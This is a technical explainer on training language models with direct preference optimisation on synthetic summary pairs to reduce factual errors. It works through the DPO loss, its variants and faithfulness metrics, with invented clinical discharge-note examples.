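# Direct preference optimisation with synthetic summary pairs and its effect on factuality

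## Summaries, factual errors and preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. Training raises the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the other. In summarisation, the prompt is a source document, and two summaries of it form a preference pair. People can read both summaries and choose the better one, but this is slow and, in medicine, expensive. Many researchers therefore use synthetic pairs, in which a program or a second language model writes or labels the summaries and no human judges them. They usually want to train a model that makes fewer claims its source does not support.

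Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. XSum pairs BBC news articles with the single introductory sentence a journalist wrote for each. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries their authors added. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) report that XSum articles average 430 words and their summaries 23, while TL;DR posts average 313 words and their summaries 31. Clinical work often draws on MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified hospital records.

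### How a model scores and writes a summary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the source x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole summary y of n tokens is the product of these numbers:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

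A product of dozens of fractions is inconveniently small, so researchers work with its logarithm, called the summary's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, the summary has probability 0.09 and a log-likelihood of about −2.41, more than half of which (−1.39) comes from the last token. Every extra token adds a negative number or zero, so long summaries tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, whatever their quality. A summary with a high log-likelihood is one the model would readily generate, but it can still be wrong.

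One set of probabilities can yield many summaries, depending on the decoding method, the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and cannot go back, so it can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose "Discharged" has probability 0.6 as the first token and "Patient" has 0.4, but the most probable continuation of "Discharged" has probability 0.5 and that of "Patient" has 0.9. Greedy decoding produces a string with probability 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial summaries at every step, and with k = 2 it would find the more probable string.

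Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the model's raw score for each token before the scores become probabilities. If the raw score of "500" is 2 higher than that of "50", then "500" is about 7.4 times as likely as "50" at temperature 1, but only 1.5 times as likely at temperature 5. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high temperature flattens the distribution and lets in tokens unrelated to the source.

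The decoding method has a large effect on factuality. Ye and colleagues scored summaries with AlignScore, an automatic metric that measures, from 0 to 100, how well a source supports a summary. On XSum, the older summarisation model BART scored 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. LLaMA-3.2, a more recent model, had a narrower spread, scoring 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3 respectively. The same model can therefore produce both better and worse summaries of a document without further training, which is why several methods for making synthetic pairs start by varying the decoding.

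### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

An invented discharge note reads, "Treated for pneumonia. Home on amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days. See GP in two weeks." Here are three faulty summaries of it.

- "Pneumonia. Take amoxicillin 50 mg three times daily." The dose contradicts the note. This is an intrinsic hallucination: it garbles information that the source contains.
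- "Pneumonia. Take amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily and stop your blood pressure tablets." Nothing in the note supports the second instruction, so this is an extrinsic hallucination.
- "Pneumonia. Take amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, 500 mg three times daily." This is extrinsic too, because the note does not mention penicillin. It also happens to be true, and a patient with an allergy would want to know it.

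A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, and none of these summaries is. Strictly, a summary is factual if its claims are true of the world, so the penicillin summary is factual but not faithful. A summary can also be faithful but false, as it would be if it copied a dose that the doctor had mistyped in the note.

Papers on summarisation often use "factuality" to mean faithfulness, and the same confusion affects test data. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that question-answering benchmarks label answers by whether they match the benchmark's reference, which is not always the same as whether they are correct.

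Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations used here follows Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they argued that hallucinations are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the summaries they studied were false. Counting even true additions as errors looks safer for a discharge note, because a checker that has only the note cannot tell the remark about penicillin from the one about blood pressure tablets.

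### Why supervised fine-tuning falls short

The standard way to teach a model to summarise is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-likelihood of reference summaries, usually written by people. The log-likelihood is a plain sum over tokens, so it gives every token equal weight. In the invented note, "500" counts for no more than "daily". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of clinical summaries, criticises SFT for treating a hallucination and a slip of grammar alike.

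SFT also includes no bad summaries. Raising the probability of "500" lowers the probability of everything else at that position, since the probabilities must sum to one. But it lowers "50" only as one of many thousands of alternatives, most of which the model would never have written, and doesn't single it out as a likely and dangerous mistake.

Reference summaries can also contain unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 XSum articles, and counted a word only if all three marked it. They found hallucinations in 76.9% of the human-written summaries, nearly always extrinsic ones, and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from four systems trained on XSum. The journalists presumably knew the facts they were adding (the study assumed this and did not check), but a model that learns to add background has to guess at it.

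Those systems are now old, and XSum is an extreme case, but human references are no better regarded now. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, cite several studies in which readers preferred summaries by large language models to the references in established datasets. In oncology, *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports hallucinations in 40.6% of plain-language summaries by human experts, compared with 9.6% of scientific summaries by language models. The two figures come from different datasets, and the experts were adding explanations for lay readers, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is hard to argue that imitating human summaries is enough to make a summariser faithful.

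Models still make factual errors when they summarise. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in summaries of XSum articles. It found them in 25% of the summaries by Llama-3.1-8B and 70% of those by the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

### From unlikelihood training to preference pairs

One way to teach a model what not to write is to show it bad text and lower the probability it gives that text. Welleck and colleagues did this in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), though they targeted repetition rather than factual errors. For each unwanted token c, they added a loss of −log(1 − p(c)). This loss shrinks as the token becomes less likely, from about 2.3 when the model gives c a probability of 0.9 to about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1.

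That fading matters. Huang and colleagues applied the same unlikelihood loss to the unfaithful passages that GPT-4o had marked, and compared it with gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss and so keeps pushing a token's probability down however improbable the token already is. Gradient ascent helped a little when the bad passages had a weight of 0.01, but higher weights did harm and eventually left the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still gave gains at a weight of 0.7. On a dialogue dataset, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlignScore to 91.8, from 90.0 with SFT on faithful summaries alone.

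Lowering a token's probability has a side effect, because the lost probability must go to other tokens. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) showed that token-level unlikelihood training can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

In 2021, Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang introduced CLIFF, a contrastive training method. They corrupted reference summaries, for instance by swapping one name for another or by masking a passage and letting a model refill it, then trained the summariser to distinguish the good versions from the corrupted ones. Huang and colleagues object that artificial errors often don't resemble the ones models make, and that the mix of errors varies by domain. They also object to treating a whole summary as bad when usually only a few words are. In their data, unsupported tokens made up 8% of the average unfaithful summary by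 Llama-3.1-8B on CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset. The share was highest, at 43%, for the 1B model on dialogues.

A preference pair requires less than any of these methods, because nobody has to mark the faulty words and neither summary has to be perfect, as long as one is better than the other. One could pair a correct summary of the invented note with the 50 mg version, and DPO would then train the model to widen the gap between their log-probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of itself. Unlike SFT, this gives the model a specific mistake to move away from, but it does not show where in the summary the mistake is. The label also has to be right, and even human raters often overlook factual errors.

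### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers use faithfulness metrics to score the trained model and often to choose the preferred summary in each pair. ROUGE, the traditional metric, is little use for either task because it counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, while an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43.

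Most automatic metrics since then build on that idea. FactCC is a classifier trained on data made for detecting factual inconsistencies. SummaC compares source and summary sentence by sentence, because entailment models are trained on sentence pairs and do badly on whole documents. AlignScore is a 355-million-parameter model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. All of them compare the summary only with the source, so a summary that copies the article's first sentence can score well because it is entailed, even if it is useless.

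A checker's scores also mean little except in comparison with other scores from the same checker. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) ran five checkers on the same news summaries in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*. The summaries scored 79.9 on FactCC, 94.6 on AlignScore and 99.6 on FaithLens, a newer checker.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well checkers agree with human labels on twelve datasets. It reports macro-F1, which averages a checker's scores on faithful and hallucinated claims, so a checker can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter checker, also called FaithLens, scored 86.4 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. AlignScore scored 75.6 overall and only 45.7 on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Many DPO studies report their gains in AlignScore, and its weaker agreement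 with human labels is a reason to treat small gains with care.

A language model can also check a summary claim by claim. In *TrueBrief* (2026), a model breaks the summary into atomic statements and judges each against the source. For the 50 mg summary, "the patient had pneumonia" would pass and "the dose is 50 mg" would fail. This shows where the error is, but the method does not necessarily catch more errors. When Si and colleagues split the claims in their test data this way, GPT-5.2's score went from 86.1 to 85.9 and AlignScore's from 75.6 to 76.1. Claim checking also does not detect omissions. *TrueBrief* found that faithfulness fell as summaries grew longer, so it averaged faithfulness with a completeness score to avoid favouring very short summaries.

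Clinical studies often count medical terms instead. UMLS-F1 uses the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of biomedical vocabulary. As *DischargeSim* (2025) describes it, a program extracts medical concepts from the generated summary and from a reference summary. Precision is the share of the generated summary's concepts that also appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's concepts that also appear in the generated summary, and F1 is their harmonic mean. MEDCON, which appears in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), works similarly, using string matching and a restricted list of categories such as drugs and disorders.

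Neither metric compares the summary with the source, and neither is designed to detect a wrong number. Suppose the reference for the invented note contains two concepts, pneumonia and amoxicillin. The summary with the tenfold dosing error contains the same two, so its F1 is 1. The harmless summary that mentions penicillin has an extra concept, which lowers its precision to two thirds and its F1 to 0.8. Concept matching also misses negation, since "no sign of pneumonia" still contains pneumonia. *Dr. Summarize* (2020) scored negation separately for that reason.

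Expert annotation, the standard against which researchers judge everything else, is scarce. Mishra and colleagues had two medical students compare 50 summaries for factual accuracy, and a doctor and two students inspect ten samples of the synthetic data. Expert annotation is also less strict than its reputation suggests. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply that rule by having five language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks. In two benchmarks, the human label followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest score with all five models; in the other two, this held for three of the five. Annotators seem to pass a summary that is mostly right. The researchers then reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful",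 and confirmed between 50% and 89% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, though they checked no more than 28 sentences in each.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels in two summarisation benchmarks 86% to 89% of the time. Where both models disagreed with the label, two people reviewed the examples and sided with the models in 71% of cases in one benchmark and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, and they agreed with each other only 83% to 88% of the time. So a checker that scores in the high eighties may be close to the limit of what such labels can measure, even after the kind of cleaning Si and colleagues relied on.

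In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of language models agreed with a panel of seven physicians more closely than a single physician did. Chance-corrected agreement was 81% for the models and 67% for the single physician. The task was to check whether a discharge summary included key facts that clinicians had chosen beforehand. This tests for omissions, but a summary containing an invented instruction could still pass.

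## The training objective, step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers fine-tune a model on good examples, then train a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. This last stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because the language model has to keep generating text while it trains. In theory, DPO reaches the same optimum with a single loss function and a fixed set of preference pairs. However, its derivation relies on assumptions about where the pairs come from, and synthetic pairs do not always meet them.

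### From preferences to rewards

Call the source x, the preferred summary y⁺ and the dispreferred summary y⁻. (Papers usually write y_w and y_l, for winner and loser.) RLHF assumes that every summary has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that people choose between two summaries partly at random, with odds that depend on the rewards. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

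P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A summary whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. If its reward is higher by 3, this rises to 95%, and it stays below 100% for any finite difference.

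The predicted choice between two summaries depends only on the difference in their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every summary of the invented discharge note would not change any predicted choice. Pairs can therefore show that one summary is better than another, but not that either is good.

To fit a reward model, engineers minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices people made.

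### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Let P₀ be the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model, and let P be the model in training. RLHF looks for the P that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

over sources x and over the summaries y that P itself writes. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from P₀. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Beta (β) is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. Without this penalty, the model could drift into text that the reward model has never learned to judge, or collapse into writing one high-scoring answer every time.

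This problem has an exact solution:

P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

P* is calculated by multiplying the reference model's probability for each summary by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible summary, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

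r(x, y) = β log [P*(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for one source into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of P from P*. The first term does not depend on P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* maximises the objective.

Suppose the invented note had only three possible summaries. The reference model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4, the one with the 50 mg dose 0.4, and the one in which the blood pressure tablets are stopped 0.2. The correct summary has a reward of 0.1 and the others have 0. With beta at 0.1, the correct summary's factor is e¹, or 2.72, so the products are 1.09, 0.4 and 0.2, and their sum, Z, is 1.69. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. With beta at 0.5, the factor is only 1.22 and the correct summary's probability rises to 0.45.

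For a real model, Z is a sum over every string the model could write. This is infeasible to compute, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning.

### How the normalising constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula, which expresses the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it. The troublesome term, β log Z(x), depends only on the source, so it is the same for both summaries in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two summaries' rewards, so the term cancels.

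This holds in the three-summary example. With beta at 0.1, beta times the log ratio is 0.048 for the correct summary and −0.052 for the 50 mg summary. The difference, 0.1, equals the difference in their rewards and does not depend on Z.

It remains to put the model in training, P, in the place of the unknown optimum P* and fit it with the same loss that fits a reward model. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

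L = −log σ(m), where m = β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)]

The margin m compares how far the trained model has moved towards the preferred summary with how far it has moved towards the dispreferred one, scaled by beta. Computing it takes four log-likelihoods, two each from the trained and reference models, without generating any text. There is no separate reward model because beta times the log ratio serves as the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

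In one of the first tests of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on human-labelled pairs of TL;DR summaries and asked GPT-4 to compare its output with the reference summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at its best setting. On CNN/DailyMail articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. GPT-4 judged how well each summary captured the important points, and nobody measured faithfulness separately, so these results are weak evidence about hallucination.

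### What one training step does

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change a model's parameters to increase that quantity fastest. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × σ(−m) × [∇ log P(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log P(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the minus sign at the front drops out. The first term in the brackets then raises the log-likelihood of the preferred summary, and the second lowers that of the dispreferred summary. Both have the same weight, σ(−m), which is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong order. (One appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints this formula with the sign inside σ reversed. The version in the main text is correct.)

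At the start of training, P and P₀ are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. The weight shrinks as the model learns the pair. If training on other pairs makes a pair's margin negative, its weight rises above 0.5.

The weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising log P(y⁺) and lowering log P(y⁻) without it. They called this baseline "unlikelihood", but it has no fading term like the one Welleck and colleagues used. It lowers log P(y⁻) by the same gradient ascent that Huang and colleagues later found destructive. Given a Reddit post to summarise, the resulting model wrote a word or a short phrase and then repeated "when" for several lines.

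The weight applies to the whole summary, so training pushes down the probability of "pneumonia" in the 50 mg summary as well as that of "50". Token-level losses are meant to solve this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and both summaries start with a log-likelihood of −20. Here are two ways in which training might end.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
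| Start | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Preferred summary rises | −17 | −23 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Both summaries fall | −21 | −27 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Suppose the preferred summary's log-probability rises by 3 to −17 and the dispreferred summary's falls by 3 to −23. The difference between the changes is 6, and multiplying it by a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.6. If the log-probabilities instead end at −21 and −27, they have fallen by 1 and 7. The difference is still 6, so the loss and the weight are the same in both cases.

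The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-likelihood of the preferred summary rises relative to that of the rejected one, so a model can reduce the loss while the preferred summary becomes less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The same relative change can therefore produce very different results for users. If the preferred summary's log-likelihood rises by 3, the summary becomes about 20 times as likely as before. If it falls by 1 while the rejected summary's falls further, the preferred summary keeps only 37% of its original probability, and the probability both summaries lose goes to texts outside the pair.

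Lowering the loss also does not guarantee that the preferred summary becomes more likely than the dispreferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the dispreferred summary a log-probability of −10 and the preferred summary −20. If training moves these to −13 and −17, the margin is 0.6 as before, but the model is still about 55 times as likely to write the dispreferred summary. The loss falls when the model shifts towards the preferred summary relative to the reference model, but that shift may be too small to change what the model writes.

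### What beta does

In the RLHF objective, a larger beta penalises divergence from the reference model more heavily. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, so beta acts through the weight. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 6 gives a margin of 0.6 and a weight of 0.35. With beta at 0.5, the same gap gives a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.05. With beta at 0.1, the gap would have to reach about 29 for the weight to fall that low. A small beta therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model before a pair almost stops influencing training.

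Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so in plain gradient descent a larger beta means bigger steps at the start. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, remove most of this effect.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" uses a default beta of 0.1, but 0.5 for TL;DR summaries. The paper reports no meaningful tuning of beta, so neither value is a recommendation. Models trained with the same beta may still end up at very different distances from their reference models, because the distance also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

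### When the labels are certain

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement between readers. Suppose that 80% of readers prefer summary A to summary B and the data contains many votes on this pair. Each vote for B adds more loss as the margin in favour of A grows, so the average loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. With beta at 0.1, this corresponds to a gap of about 14 between the two summaries' log-ratios. Widening the gap further increases the loss.

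Synthetic pairs rarely have conflicting labels. If a program changes 500 mg to 50 mg and marks the original as preferred, it will do so every time, so no pair in the data favours the altered dose. The loss −log σ(m), where m is the margin, then has no minimum. It falls from 0.44 at a margin of 0.6 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6, and a wider margin always lowers it slightly further.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty, though still in the derivation, restrains nothing when one output always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model gives the losing output a probability of zero, however large beta is.

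Human data can have this problem too. If the true preference is 80% and the dataset holds a single vote, the observed preference is 100%. Collecting more labels would help with human data, but not with labels from a program.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF may suffer less. Engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards implied by labels that treat a preference as certain, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection. Engineers limit the damage by stopping training early. A short run with a low learning rate will not drive any probability to zero, but the stopping point then partly determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which beta is meant to control.

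### IPO and label smoothing

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which has a definite target. Write h for the gap before beta scales it, which was 6 in the worked example. For each pair, IPO minimises

(h − 1 / (2β))²

The target gap is 5 when beta is 0.1 and 1 when beta is 0.5. In the worked example, a gap of 6 would exceed the target, so IPO would narrow it slightly.

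IPO and DPO differ most clearly when two outputs start at 50% each and one always wins. IPO raises the winner's probability to 62% if beta is 1 and to 99.3% if beta is 0.1, while DPO pushes it towards 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared the methods by gradient descent on a toy problem with three outputs, running 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. When the comparisons ranked the outputs consistently, DPO converged on always choosing the top one at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was large. They report that DPO drives the probability of an output that never wins to zero. A synthetic bad summary is usually such an output, because it appears in only one pair and loses.

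These toy problems contain no language, and a fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant to whatever gap the reference model already had. In the pair that started at −20 for the preferred summary and −10 for the dispreferred one, the dispreferred summary led by 10. If IPO meets its target of 5 exactly, that lead shrinks to 5, which still makes the dispreferred summary about 150 times as likely as the preferred one.

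Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but treats each label as slightly doubtful. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, called this version conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO*, by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), gives its loss as

(1 − ε) × L(y⁺ preferred) + ε × L(y⁻ preferred)

where ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. The weight in the gradient simplifies to σ(−m) − ε, which is the ordinary DPO weight minus a constant. With ε at 0.1, the weight reaches zero when the implied probability of the preferred summary winning is 90%. That happens at a margin of 2.2 or, with beta at 0.1, a gap of 22. Past that point, the weight is negative and training narrows the gap.

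The table compares the three losses on a single pair, with beta and ε both at 0.1.

| Gap | DPO weight | Weight with label smoothing | Effect of IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | widens the gap |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | none |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | narrows the gap |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.00 | narrows the gap |
| 40 | 0.02 | −0.08 | narrows the gap |

Neither method fully prevents over-optimisation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes IPO's advantage to its use of bounded preferences, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can overwhelm the penalty. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and found over-optimisation with all three. Bounding the reward on each pair evidently does not stop a model from learning the wrong thing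 from the pairs as a whole.

Wrong labels need a different correction from overconfident ones. *ROPO* (2024) argues that DPO can amplify a wrong label because the weight is largest when the implicit reward disagrees with the label. If a checker has wrongly marked the 50 mg summary as preferred, and the model has learned from other pairs to avoid such errors, the margin on this pair might be −2. The mislabelled pair would then have a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair at a margin of 2.

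Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss, robust DPO, that cancels the average effect of flipped labels. Its weight is σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε), so with ε at 0.1 it adds 0.125 to the DPO weight, whereas label smoothing subtracts 0.1. In their experiments on film reviews and chatbot dialogues, robust DPO performed better than label smoothing when labels were noisy. But on a synthetic pair whose label is certain and correct, it would make the lack of a stopping point worse, because its weight never falls below 0.125.

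Both corrections apply one error rate to the whole dataset. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives each pair its own probability, so a pair labelled 0.95 counts almost fully and one labelled 0.55 counts for little. This could suit pairs labelled by a faithfulness metric, which already produces a score. The difficulty would be turning a difference in AlignScore into a calibrated probability that one summary is more faithful than the other.

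### When a step makes a summary more likely

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a condition for whether a single gradient step raises or lowers a response's probability. The condition compares the share of its pairs that the response actually wins with the average probability of winning that the model's implicit rewards give it in those pairs. If the actual share is higher, the step raises the response's probability, and if it is lower, the step reduces it. The change is bigger when the gap is wider.

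Suppose the correct summary of the invented note appears in four pairs. It is preferred to three corrupted versions and rejected in favour of a fuller summary, so its win rate is 75%. At the start of training, the implied probability that it is preferred is 50% in every pair. The first step raises the summary's probability, which keeps rising until the implied probability averages 75% across the pairs. If the summary had instead appeared in only two pairs, preferred in one and rejected in the other, the first step would not change its probability.

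Most synthetic summaries appear in only one pair, so the preferred summary has a win rate of 100%. Its implied probability is always below 100%, so by this condition every step should raise the summary's log-probability. The drop from −20 to −21 in the worked example should therefore be impossible.

The proof lets the probability of each response move independently, but in a real model all responses share the same parameters, so a step that changes one changes others. Kim and colleagues tested this with preferred and dispreferred responses that ChatGPT-4o wrote for 64 prompts. When they took a step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely and an unrelated response barely moved, as the condition predicts. A close paraphrase of the preferred response also became more likely, although it was not in the data. When they took one step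 on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to overlap in meaning between responses. Summarisation pairs should be especially prone to it, since both summaries describe the same document and may differ by only one number.

### What synthetic pairs strain

The derivation treats labels as noisy human choices that reflect a hidden reward. In principle, the noise shows how serious an error is. A summary with a serious error loses nearly every comparison, while a slightly awkward one loses only a little over half, so with enough votes the estimated reward difference is larger for the serious error. A program's labels don't vary in this way. The tenfold dosing error and a harmless change of wording each produce one pair with one certain label, and DPO gives both pairs the same weight at the same margin. Whoever builds the pairs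 has to supply the missing information about severity by choosing which errors to include and how often.

Methods that correct for wrong labels have a related weakness. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that labels flip at random, at a known rate ε. A faithfulness checker is more likely to repeat the same kind of mistake, such as favouring summaries that copy the source. No single value of ε describes a checker that is nearly always right about names but often wrong about doses. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse both mislabelled and uncertain pairs when training stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. They find that generalisation worsens as noise increases, at a rate that depends on the type of noise and on the data.

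The theory also needs pairs that cover what the model itself writes. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model writes both outputs and people label them. In their TL;DR experiment, the pairs came instead from a different model with similar training. When no suitable reference model exists, they recommend making one by fine-tuning on the preferred outputs. For synthetic pairs, this fine-tuning makes the good summaries more typical of the reference model, but it doesn't ensure that the bad ones contain mistakes the model would make.

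If the pairs leave out some possible summaries, the loss has many solutions. For example, if the only pair from the three possible summaries of the invented note compares the correct summary with the 50 mg one, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A model that gives the correct summary 0.6, the 50 mg summary 0.2 and the blood pressure summary 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about IPO with a three-output example, and Kim and colleagues prove it for DPO in general.

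The RLHF objective would rule out the second of those models, because its penalty for leaving the reference model covers everything the model can write. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so minimising the loss cannot guarantee that the model stays close to the reference model anywhere else. In practice, the model usually stays close because it starts as a copy of the reference model and training changes it in small steps, but no term in the loss would correct it if it began to recommend stopping the blood pressure tablets.

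## Pairs made by editing summaries

An easy way to make a preference pair is to edit one summary. A program or a language model can insert an error into a good summary, making the edited version the dispreferred one, or correct a faulty summary, making the edited version the preferred one. For the invented discharge note, one could change 500 mg to 50 mg in the correct summary, or wait for a model to write 50 mg and then correct the dose.

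Inserting errors into an accurate summary can produce the same two texts as correcting a flawed one, but it works only if the starting summary really is accurate and the model being trained is likely to make similar mistakes. Correcting errors works only if the editor can find them.

### Damaging and correcting clinical summaries

Mishra and colleagues tried both directions in SYNFAC-EDIT, their early study of clinical summaries. They wanted data resembling the corrections that doctors make to machine-written text, but privacy rules make such corrections hard to collect, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce the edits in the doctors' place. The sources were hospital notes from MIMIC-III, and the summaries were the discharge instructions that patients take home.

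To damage a summary, the GPT model received the note and the reference instructions. It had to list an equal number of ADD and OMIT edits before applying them. The result had to sound plausible and be at most five words longer than the original. Mishra and colleagues argue that these two operations are enough because a replacement is an omission followed by an addition. For example, an editor can change "high fever" to "mild fever" by omitting "high" and adding "mild".

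To make pairs in the other direction, they fine-tuned a small model on 20,000 held-out notes and had it write summaries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then tried to improve these summaries under similar rules.

Mishra and colleagues define a damaging ADD as one that copies material from the note that isn't needed for diagnosis and treatment, and a damaging OMIT as one that removes material that is. They call both results hallucinations, though neither operation invents anything. A summary that leaves out a warning is incomplete, but everything in it may still be faithful to the note. These pairs therefore mostly teach a model which facts to include.

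In one example from the paper, the reference instructions for a patient who bled internally while taking anticoagulants list five symptoms that call for immediate help. GPT-4 deleted two of them, shortness of breath and palpitations, and added mentions of anaemia, a reaction to heparin and possible liver damage from another drug. A doctor judged both deletions harmful, because the patient might ignore those symptoms, and all three additions harmless. GPT-3.5 proposed nine edits to the same instructions, seven of which inserted "please", "please note that" or "and".

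### What the experts thought of the edits

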